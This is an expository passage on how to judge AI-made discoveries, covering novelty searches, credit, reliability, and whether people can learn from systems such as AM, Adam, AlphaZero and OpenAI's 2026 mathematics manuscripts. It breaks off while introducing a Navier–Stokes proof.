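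Boden's distinction matters because "new" can mean new to the thinker or new in history, and a claim to have produced new knowledge requires the second. If a schoolgirl works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to 180°, her thinking may be as impressive as that of the first person who had the idea, but she has added nothing to mathematics. The data-mining definition requires only that a pattern be new to the system and preferably to the user, so a program could meet it by finding something every specialist knows.

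### Must a person be able to follow the reasons?

Philosophers disagree most about how clear a system's process must be to people. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know everything in it that bears on whether to believe the result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits prevent that person from ever knowing all of this. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque because no person or group could follow such fast and complex calculations. People therefore have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

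Julian Newman has objected that opacity is a sign of bad software engineering, because people can check a well-designed program part by part. This objection is less convincing for neural networks. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students often write training programs and can see how they work, yet the trained network is still opaque. Better engineering would make the training program clearer, but not necessarily the network it produces.

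Reliabilists think a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the person who holds it doesn't understand that process. People trust their eyesight on this basis, though few could explain how vision works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the idea to simulations and call it computational reliabilism.

Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements, see whether differently built models agree, review past successes and failures, and ask experts. Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak by itself. Agreement between models can hide a shared mistake, as a majority vote can. In one of their examples, two simulations of a flu-like epidemic had the same starting conditions, so an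 error in those conditions could have skewed both results.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and discusses a difficult case. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photos to tell people who were wanted or convicted from people with no convictions. Its AUC was 0.954, so given one photo from each group, it would rank them correctly about 95% of the time. Durán describes this as classifying 95% of faces correctly, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, as it should if the original labels contained a real pattern. Durán says these results don't justify believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. Looking inside the network wouldn't help, since that would show which features produced a label but not whether those features have anything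 to do with crime.

This seems awkward for a reliabilist, because a process that is right 95% of the time sounds reliable. Durán replies that a reliable process tends to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, and that accuracy on one test is not enough to establish this. The range makes a big difference here. Suppose the network correctly classifies 95% of wanted or convicted people and 95% of everyone else. About 40% of the photos showed wanted or convicted people, so about 93% of the people it labelled as criminals would be wanted or convicted. In a city where one person in 100 is wanted or convicted, about 16% would be.

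But most people would reject the classifier even if it did well in the city, because they know of no good reason why a face should show that someone is a criminal. If Durán relies on that kind of background knowledge, his theory depends on reasons after all. Durán and Formanek partly accept this by requiring researchers to give reasons for trusting their methods of checking a simulation. They admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends. The dispute is then whether the reasons must concern the result itself or can concern the process that produced it.

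In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that a reliable source can pass knowledge on, but that producing knowledge requires understanding why the claim is true. Hila thinks that language models only transmit what others have already established, and worries that people who rely on them will stop trying to understand things. The claim about transmission may fit a model answering a question about history. It fits less well when a model writes a new proof, because the proof consists of reasons that mathematicians may be able to follow.

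### Opaque models and independent evidence

Philosophers have long distinguished how people come up with a claim from how they justify it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that an opaque neural network can suggest a claim without weakening it, provided that scientists then justify the claim in some other way. Similarly, if a chemist gets an idea in a dream and experiments confirm it, it doesn't matter whether dreams are reliable.

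Duede's first example is about knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its signature, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then calculated which measurements affected its predictions most. These were the real and imaginary parts of a quantity called μ, and another quantity, λ. The mathematicians combined them into something new, the "natural slope", which is the real part of λ/μ, and guessed how it was related to the signature. Some specially constructed knots broke their first guess, so they revised it and proved this for every hyperbolic knot K (a large class of knots):

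|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, vol and inj are two other geometric measurements, and c is the same number for every knot. The theorem limits how far twice the signature can be from the slope. Its proof does not depend on the network, so it would be valid even if the network's predictions were wrong.

One objection is that the mathematicians looked inside the network when they calculated which measurements mattered. Duede replies that they could have found the same measurements more slowly by trying different combinations of inputs. The proof also doesn't use that calculation.

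The second example is predicting where aftershocks will happen. The best existing theory had an AUC of 0.583, not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance, while a neural network reached 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts, which geophysicists could use to build a better theory. The network may not have been necessary, because Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo later matched its accuracy with a formula that had only two adjustable numbers. That weakens the case for such a complex network, but not Duede's argument, which would work just as well if the formula had led researchers to those quantities.

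Duede's argument covers only claims that people can justify independently. When the network's output is itself the finding, such as the predicted shape of a protein that nobody has measured, scientists need a reason to trust the network. Duede doubts that accuracy on past cases is usually enough, and Durán would want other evidence of reliability too.

The automated network defender could produce both kinds of output. If it reports that an intruder controls a machine and analysts then find the intruder's program there, it doesn't matter how the defender reached that conclusion. If they find nothing, their only evidence for the report is the defender's record.

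### AM and its interpreter

Douglas Lenat's program AM, written in the 1970s, shows how hard it can be to say what a system has discovered. AM started with elementary concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for deciding what to explore. For example, it found that some numbers are not the product of two smaller numbers, and it studied these exceptions, the prime numbers, because one of its rules was to examine exceptions.

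Lenat, in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour, along with theorems such as unique factorisation (every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way). A chapter of his thesis, *Evaluating AM* (1978), gives less impressive figures. AM defined about 200 new concepts. About 130 were reasonable to explore, of which only two dozen or so were significant, and the others were "real losers", such as the operation of composing composition with itself. The word "theorems" was also generous, because AM could prove almost nothing and tested its conjectures mainly on examples.

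Lenat counted an idea from AM as new only if neither he nor the user had known it before. He included himself because he might have unconsciously written rules that led AM to things he already knew. He reports two ideas that met this standard.

The first was a set of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. AM found a regularity in how these numbers factorise, and Lenat then developed a small theory about them. He later learned that Ramanujan had defined the same numbers and found the same regularity by 1915. In Boden's terms, the idea was new to its maker but not in history. Lenat says the later results overlap only partly with Ramanujan's, so some may have been new, but he had worked on them by hand. The chapter acknowledges that only a human developer brought AM's best examples "to full fruition".

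The second idea used Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a set contains 0°, 1° and every angle up to 180° that is a prime number of degrees, then any angle up to 180° is within 1° of the sum of two angles in the set. This is true because it relies on the conjecture only for numbers up to 180, where anyone can check it. Lenat adds that smaller sets with this property are hard to find. But AM's set has 43 angles, and a set of 19 also works: 0°, 2°, 4° and so on up to 18°, plus 20°, 40°, 60° and so on up to 180°. Primes are not especially good for this purpose, so the result may be new, but it isn't very interesting.

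Other researchers found it difficult to work out what had produced AM's results. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in their paper *AM*, used the program as an example of AI research that impresses people without stating its theoretical content clearly. They called its techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat's thesis listed 243 rules, for instance, but he acknowledged that the code had combined some of them, leaving about 150, a few of them very large. Details like this affect who deserves the credit. The program has done some of the discovering if its rules are general, but much less if the programmer wrote them to reach results he already had in mind.

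In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown gave their own explanation of why AM appeared to work. AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a programming language with roots in mathematics, and made new concepts by changing the code slightly. One program tested whether two lists were equal by comparing their first items and then the rest of each list. Deleting the comparison of the items leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Small changes to Lisp code often turned one mathematical concept into another, so much of AM's success came from the choice of language. Lenat and Brown also credited the person interpreting the output, who could recognise a familiar idea in a few lines of code.

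Lenat's experiments fit this explanation. When he gave all the starting concepts the same worth, AM did noticeably worse but still functioned. When he removed the concept of equality, it no longer discovered numbers. The explanation also suggests why AM's success was hard to repeat. In heuristics, unlike elementary mathematics, small changes to the code rarely produced anything useful. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success because its behaviour was interesting and novel, but a methodological failure because researchers did not do the follow-up studies needed to understand why it succeeded and failed.

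### Adam and the yeast genes

The robot scientist Adam is a clearer case, because it got its evidence from experiments. *The Automation of Science* (King et al., 2009) describes how Adam combined a computer model of yeast metabolism with a robotic laboratory. Biologists believed that yeast contained certain enzymes but did not know which genes coded for them. Adam looked for yeast genes that resembled genes for the same enzymes in other organisms. To test each candidate, it grew a yeast strain that lacked the gene, added substances connected with the missing enzyme, and measured whether growth changed as the hypothesis predicted.

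Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. King and colleagues report that the experiments supported, at the 5% significance level, 12 hypotheses for which there had been no earlier evidence. If all 20 hypotheses had been false, about one would have passed by chance. The researchers also confirmed Adam's conclusions about one enzyme with their own experiments.

The researchers searched the literature and found strong existing evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses, which was missing from the database Adam used. Those six results were correct but already known, like AM's numbers with many divisors. Adam differs from AM in that a biologist who distrusts its methods, or can't follow them, can grow the same strains and measure them. Nobody has to recognise a promising idea in the output and develop it by hand. But people chose the organism, built the model and decided what kind of question Adam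 would work on. All its discoveries identified which gene codes for a given enzyme.

### Four kinds of new knowledge

How much evidence a discovery needs depends on what kind of thing the system has found.

| Kind | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A new instance | A yeast gene that codes for a certain enzyme | A sound test of that case |
| A new general rule | The theorem about knots | A proof, or successful predictions in varied new cases |
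| A new method | The ring attack on KataGo | Repeated success, including when others use it |
| A new concept | The natural slope of a knot | Results that people could not easily state or find without it |

All four also require a search for earlier work. An instance is the easiest to establish, because one good experiment may be enough. Finding a software flaw is usually the discovery of an instance.

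Examples alone cannot prove a rule that covers infinitely many cases. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A program like AM that tests conjectures on examples could easily accept the formula as always true. Outside mathematics, proof is rarely possible, so researchers should look for cases likely to break the rule, as the mathematicians did with their first guess about knots.

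A method has to work reliably, and a claim that it improves on existing methods also needs a comparison with them. Amateurs showed that the ring attack works reliably when they copied it and beat top Go programs. Whether people can learn a method from the system is a separate question, since a method could work every time for a program but be too complicated for a person. A method can also be new in one field and familiar in another. *Some Recent Human-Computer Discoveries in Science and What Accounts for Them* traces several findings in biology, chemistry and physics to new ways of representing the problem, and notes that scientists can borrow parts of these representations from other fields.

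Concepts are the hardest outputs to judge, because a definition is neither true nor false. AM could produce 200 concepts, so producing one is no achievement in itself. Ramanujan's work showed that numbers with unusually many divisors were worth defining, but nobody has found a use for composing composition with itself. It may take years to find out whether a new concept is useful.

A developer's claim that the night-shift defender has "discovered a new attack pattern" could mean any of the four. The system may have found one intruder using an unfamiliar program, which analysts can confirm by examining the machine. It may have found that intruders who disable a certain log usually steal passwords within the hour, which would need testing on other companies' networks. The "pattern" might also be a technique that attackers could use elsewhere, or a new category for attacks that analysts already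 knew about. The category would be useful if it helped analysts catch intruders they had been missing.

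## How are novelty and credit checked?

Claiming a discovery means claiming that nobody made it earlier. An experiment or a proof can show that a result is true, but checking whether it is new requires searching what other people have written, said and tried. Credit needs a separate check, because a system can reach a new result with an idea it got from a published paper or from the person who wrote the prompt.

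### Searching for earlier work

A novelty check starts by specifying what is supposed to be new and which earlier work to compare it with. The claim that a result is absent from one database is much weaker than the claim that it is absent from every journal. A theorem can be new even if the argument used to prove it is old, and vice versa, so each needs its own search.

A keyword search can miss earlier work because people give the same idea different names. Lenat called the numbers with many divisors that his program AM found "maximally divisible", but Ramanujan had called them "highly composite", so a search for Lenat's phrase would have missed Ramanujan's paper. Some search software handles this by turning each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It can still miss an earlier theorem that implies the new result, because the paper proving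 the theorem may never mention that special case.

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested a program that proposes research ideas and checks their novelty itself. The program often classified established techniques as new, including a standard way of splitting training data into small batches.

The next step is to ask specialists, especially those whose work is closest to the result. They may know of an unpublished proof, or recognise their own argument in different terms. But their judgements can differ, because almost every result resembles something earlier. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that judging whether a proof is original is even harder than judging whether it is correct, and quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt: "Nothing in math is totally without precedent."

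The developer should also search the system's training data and what users have typed into it. Suppose a biologist describes an unpublished finding to a chatbot, and the company later trains a model on that conversation. A literature search would not turn up the finding, even though the biologist already knew it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians have alleged that OpenAI used their data and ideas for its September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI denies. Usually only the company can search its own records, and it has an interest in finding nothing, so a search by an outside auditor with access to them would be more convincing.

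### Why a failed search never proves novelty

Suppose that half of the results a system presents as new are already known, and that a search finds the earlier work 80% of the time when it exists. Out of 100 results, 50 are old. The search catches 40 of these and misses 10, so 60 results pass and one in six of them is old. In general, if p is the share of results that are already known and s is the chance that the search finds the earlier work, then

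P(known, given that the search found nothing) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If some of the results are old, a search is certain to identify them all only when its success rate, s, is 1. No search is that good, because nobody can look through every thesis, private notebook and conversation. A second search with the same success rate would leave only 2 old results among the remaining 52, if its misses were independent of the first search's. But two searches of the same database tend to miss the same papers.

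Researchers can at least estimate how much earlier work a search misses. They can reword results they know are old and see how many the searchers trace. For a large batch, they can also have two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds earlier work for 30 results and the other for 24, with 18 in common. The second team found 60% of the first team's results, so it probably found about 60% of all the old results, which puts the total at about 40. Together the teams found 36, so about four old results remain undetected, or more if both teams tend to overlook the same kinds of paper.

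### Can experts recognise a new idea?

A proposed research idea has no proof or experiment to examine yet, so reviewers can judge only its description. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers. Forty-nine of them wrote ideas on set topics, and a language model produced ideas on the same topics. Software rewrote all the ideas in one style, and reviewers scored them without knowing where they came from.

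The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the ideas the human researchers submitted. Most of the researchers thought of their idea on the spot, so it may not have been among their best. The model also repeated itself often, and only about 200 of its 4,000 initial ideas on a topic were not near-duplicates of others.

The AI ideas lost their advantage when people carried them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts each spend more than 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea and write a short paper about it. Blinded reviewers then scored the papers. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on all the main measures, including novelty, and the human ideas scored higher on many of them. A plan that sounds original may become a familiar experiment once someone has to work out the details.

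Some AI ideas are also copies. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 research documents written by AI. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without acknowledging the source. The researchers whose work had been matched were asked to confirm the overlap. Automated plagiarism detectors detected these cases poorly. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%, but even 14% would be a serious problem. Reviewers who only score an idea have less reason to look for its source, so a search is still needed when an idea scores high on novelty.

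### The ten Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Decoder reported that the announcement sounded as if GPT-5 had written the proofs itself.

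Bloom quickly objected. On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. The OpenAI researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

The announcement relied on one mathematician's list as if it covered everything mathematicians knew. The phrase "found solutions" added to the confusion because it can mean either locating a published proof or inventing a new one. But the episode also showed that GPT-5 was good at searching by meaning, since it found papers that an expert on these problems had missed. That makes such systems useful for checking whether results are new, including their own.

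Since then, AI systems have helped solve problems that had no known solution. By January 2026, several more problems had moved from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's site. According to Storyboard18, AI made progress by itself in some cases and found earlier work in others, so the count of solved problems still included both. In May, OpenAI announced an AI disproof of an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof has already led to further work.

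A list of single successes doesn't show how often a system fails, so researchers need to choose the problems in advance to measure this. First Proof, a test from February 2026, used ten problems that its authors had already solved, and they kept their answers encrypted while others worked on the problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on all ten and sharing the attempts. First Proof's design makes it hard for a system to copy the answers, but a correct answer adds little new knowledge because the authors already had one.

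Epoch AI, a research institute, has a set of unsolved problems, which numbered 68 in September 2026, and allows a fixed budget for each. If a system solved 7 of them, readers would also know that it had failed to solve the other 61 within that budget. They would still need to ask how hard people had tried to solve those 7, since a problem can stay open simply because few people have worked on it.

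### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of results from an unreleased model. The table shows the main figures.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | About 4,000 |
| Manuscripts published | 722 |
| Groups of related results | 372 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn the next day | 3 |
| Other manuscripts revised within days | 14 |
| Main results with a formal proof in Lean | 300, or 42% of the remaining 719 |

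The last figure comes from Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Despite its title, Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that a formal proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

OpenAI withdrew three preprints because of a single wrong sign. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). News reports disagree about who found it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's own audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

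The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the error rate is unknown because mathematicians had barely started checking the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the formally checked manuscripts first.

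Random sampling would give a better estimate of the error rate. If mathematicians checked 60 randomly chosen manuscripts from the 419 without a formal proof and found serious errors in six, the rate would probably be between 5% and 20%. They would need to allow for manuscripts that depend on each other, since one wrong sign can cause errors in several.

By late November, human checking was far behind. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. One important result, a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, was still unverified, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University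 of Chile found better citation of other authors in the papers he looked at.

On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a 47-year-old claim that some easily defined formulas cannot be calculated efficiently. Anthropic's formal proof passed three independently written checkers, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians. A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge-led team found such a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work, though the team's leader thinks the formal proof is probably sound.

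For famous problems like these, specialists can be fairly sure that the theorem is new, because they would have heard of an earlier proof. Novelty is harder to establish for obscure results. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suggested that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the model did choose them, "open problem" might mean only that nobody had asked, and a new answer could be as routine as the product of two random 40-digit numbers.

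### Why the failures matter

If each group of results answers one of the 4,000 problems, OpenAI published answers to about 9% of them. But a group might answer several of these problems or none. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the model may have solved others. The true success rate could therefore be higher than 9%, or lower if many of the proofs are wrong.

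Figures for computing time and spending are also hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If all 4,000 attempts took three hours each, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 groups. OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each of the ten results it had announced a few months earlier. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

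The number of problems a system fails to solve affects how far to trust its proofs until someone has checked them. Suppose a system can solve 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but false proof for 5% of the rest. It will produce 300 true proofs and 185 false ones, so 38% of its apparent solutions are wrong. If developers had given it only 400 problems, including the same 300, it would have produced 5 false proofs, and under 2% of its apparent solutions would be wrong.

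The problem is worse in experimental science. If researchers test 4,000 false hypotheses at the 5% significance level, about 200 will pass by chance. Anyone who sees only those 200 could mistake them for discoveries.

OpenAI published how many problems it had tried, but Sutherland wants it to also name the thousands that the model failed to solve. Other researchers could then see which kinds of problem the model fails on and avoid repeating the same attempts. If OpenAI also published the failed proofs, mathematicians could learn how often the model's false arguments look convincing.

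### Who deserves the credit?

The ten results OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 caused a dispute about credit. One of them improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own. Miller considers this effectively plagiarism.

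Another result shows that at least one group (a kind of algebraic structure) can't be approximated by simpler ones in a certain way. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result creative and elementary. Human mathematicians often make progress by combining two papers, so the result could be new even though the ideas it combined weren't.

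But the earlier papers contradict OpenAI's first announcement, which said that nobody had made progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade. OpenAI later changed the wording. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to give proper credit in the paper and blames the company's publicity. OpenAI said it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians.

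In September 2026, a dispute arose over ideas that came from users. Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the discovery could still be real and new to the published literature, but part of the credit would belong to the group.

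To find out how much the shared findings mattered, Anthropic could check when the group shared them and whether the model that made the discovery could have received them in its training or instructions. It could then give the same task to a version of Claude that had never received them. If that version succeeded repeatedly, Claude probably didn't need the group's help, though the group would still have been first. If it failed, the findings may have been essential, although a few failures could be bad luck.

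Credit is hard to divide into percentages even with full records. If a result needs both an old theorem and a new calculation, removing either one leaves nothing, so either could be given all the credit. In the Robbins problem, for example, the program's proof relied on earlier work to settle the question. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had obtained with AI. The number theorist Ana Caraiani made a similar point about credit, calling the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026). Experts were still evaluating the proof at the time.

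### Recording who did what

Developers can record who did each part of the work instead of giving percentages. An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted about its October release, asks AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing cost. The table adds other factors that affect credit and compares them with what OpenAI had made public.

| Part of the work | What to record | OpenAI's October release |
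|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Who posed it, and why they believed it was open | Unclear for some problems |
| Supplying ideas | Prompts, documents, users' contributions and earlier papers | Citations in the papers, but no prompts |
| Producing the result | Model, tools, computing power and number of attempts | Average computing power and number of problems, but not the model's name |
| Selecting the output | Who chose it, by what rule and from how many | OpenAI chose what it considered significant |
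| Verifying it | Who checked that it is correct, and who checked that it is new | Formal proofs for 42% of the main results |
| Writing it up | Who wrote and edited the text | Mostly the model, with human editing of at least one paper |

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. That suggests people gave little help while the model was working, but one prompt can contain anything from a bare question to a detailed plan for the proof. Without the prompts, readers can't tell how much of the thinking people had already done.

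Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes exceptions to OpenAI's standard procedure, including the special case of the Hodge conjecture and a result about the Riemann zeta function whose write-up was edited by people for readability. A record for each result would show such differences. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups. It keeps earlier versions of corrected manuscripts public, so readers can see what each correction changed.

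The same record would help a company whose automated network defense system reports an attack pattern as new. An analyst may have described the pattern in a note the week before, and the system may have processed that note. If the company keeps dated copies of everything the system receives, it can check them for earlier descriptions of the pattern before announcing a discovery.

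## Can people learn what the system has found?

A discovery can be true and new without anyone learning from it. Suppose an automated network defender finds a pattern in a company's logs that predicts attacks. The company can block connections that match the pattern even if its analysts get no better at spotting attacks themselves. Researchers have to test the people as well as the system to find out whether the people have learned anything.

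### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises. A weak learner gets better at predicting as it sees more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as a written rule. An ultra-strong learner also teaches the rule to people, who then perform better than people who studied only the data. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) adds that accuracy is easy to measure but comprehensibility is not, so a field that judges programs by accuracy alone will tend to neglect the other two criteria.

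The ultra-strong criterion makes comprehensibility measurable, because it compares the scores of two groups:

(average score with the data and the machine's rule) − (average score with the data alone) > 0

Researchers would assign people to the groups at random, give them equal time, and test them on new cases. The table shows invented scores for three groups of trainee analysts learning to recognise attacks.

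| What the group studied | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example logs only | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Example logs and a short rule | 50% | 85% | 35 points |
| Example logs and a very long rule | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

Trainees given no rule improved by 20 points through examples and practice. The short rule therefore accounts for 15 of the 35 points gained by the trainees who received it. Trainees given the long rule improved by 10 points, which is 10 points less than they would have improved without it. If the test had not included a group with no rule, the long rule would have seemed to help.

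If trainees can look at the rule during the test, a good score may only show that they can follow instructions, so a stricter test would take the rule away. The answer key has to come from what really happened, not from the system.

### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Muggleton and colleagues (2018) were the first to demonstrate ultra-strong learning in an experiment. They used inductive logic programming, in which a program learns logical rules from examples and background facts. The rules can describe relations, for instance that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of one of Y's parents.

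The participants could not reliably work out such a relational concept from the examples, but when given the program's definition, they could apply it correctly to new cases. So some ideas are hard for people to find but easy to use once a person or machine has stated them. This is encouraging for machine discovery, although few machine discoveries would be easier to explain than a definition that fits in a few lines of logic.

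A correct explanation can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai and colleagues (2020) had people learn simple two-player games, either by themselves or with the help of a theory that a program had learned. The theory helped significantly if it fell within a "cognitive window" (roughly, if it was simple enough for people to absorb and apply). Like the trainees with the long rule, people given a theory outside this window did significantly worse than people who learned without help.

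Language models might solve this problem by putting a machine's rules into plain English. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tried something similar and concluded that explanations written by language models "do not yet suffice" to teach people an active learning strategy, a way of choosing which examples to ask about next. Later models may explain things better, but their explanations will still have to pass the same test, however well they read.

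### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

These experiments used rules that were already written in symbols. Most of today's strongest systems are neural networks, which contain no written rules, so researchers first have to extract one. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a good system to study because it learned by playing against itself, without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its network for chess ideas that people lacked and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

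AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a set of weights for those numbers. To find one, they take positions in which AlphaZero looked ahead along several lines of play and clearly preferred one of them, then search for weights w that satisfy

w · z(preferred line) > w · z(rejected line)

Here z is the network's list of numbers for a position on that line. They look for solutions in which most of the weights are zero, so that each concept depends on only a few of the numbers. They then use positions that express the concept strongly as examples of it.

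Many such concepts will be useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues filter them in two ways. They test whether a concept is teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on the examples, and keep the concept only if that version then chooses better moves in new positions of the same kind. They test whether it is novel by comparing how the network responds to AlphaZero's games and to human games. A concept passes if the patterns from AlphaZero's games capture it better than those from human games.

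Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles, and then solved new ones. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn.

Four people is a very small sample. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from an easier second set.

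Top grandmasters are scarce, but researchers could use each player as their own control. They could teach a player a random half of the concepts and include puzzles on all the concepts in the final round. Practice should help with both halves, while teaching should help mainly with the concepts taught.

The novelty filter is also limited because it compares concepts with a collection of games. A strong player may understand an idea that rarely appears in games because opponents avoid it. I trust the result about teachability, which the researchers at least tested on people, more than the claim that the concepts were new to chess.

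### Go after AlphaGo

Go offers a much larger sample but a weaker design. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and professionals later began to study with programs of similar strength. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman program to compare each move with the alternatives, generating 58 billion hypothetical game patterns, about 10,000 per move.

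Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more novel moves, ones not found in the earlier records, and these became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

The timing fits that explanation, but other changes in the same years, such as more online practice, could also have raised standards. A sudden improvement soon after strong programs became available would be better evidence than a gradual one that had started earlier. A comparison with similar players who got the programs later would be better still, since those players would stand in for Michie's data-only group.

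Even if the programs caused the improvement, players may have copied moves without understanding them. Someone who memorises a program's opening will score highly when a similar program rates their moves. The moves are probably good, but the player might not know how to respond as soon as the opponent does something unexpected. Researchers could check for this by looking separately at play in positions too unusual for memorised moves to help.

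### The Navier–Stokes proof

In chess and Go, people can at least see whether they win more often. It is harder to tell what they have learned from a long proof. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow:

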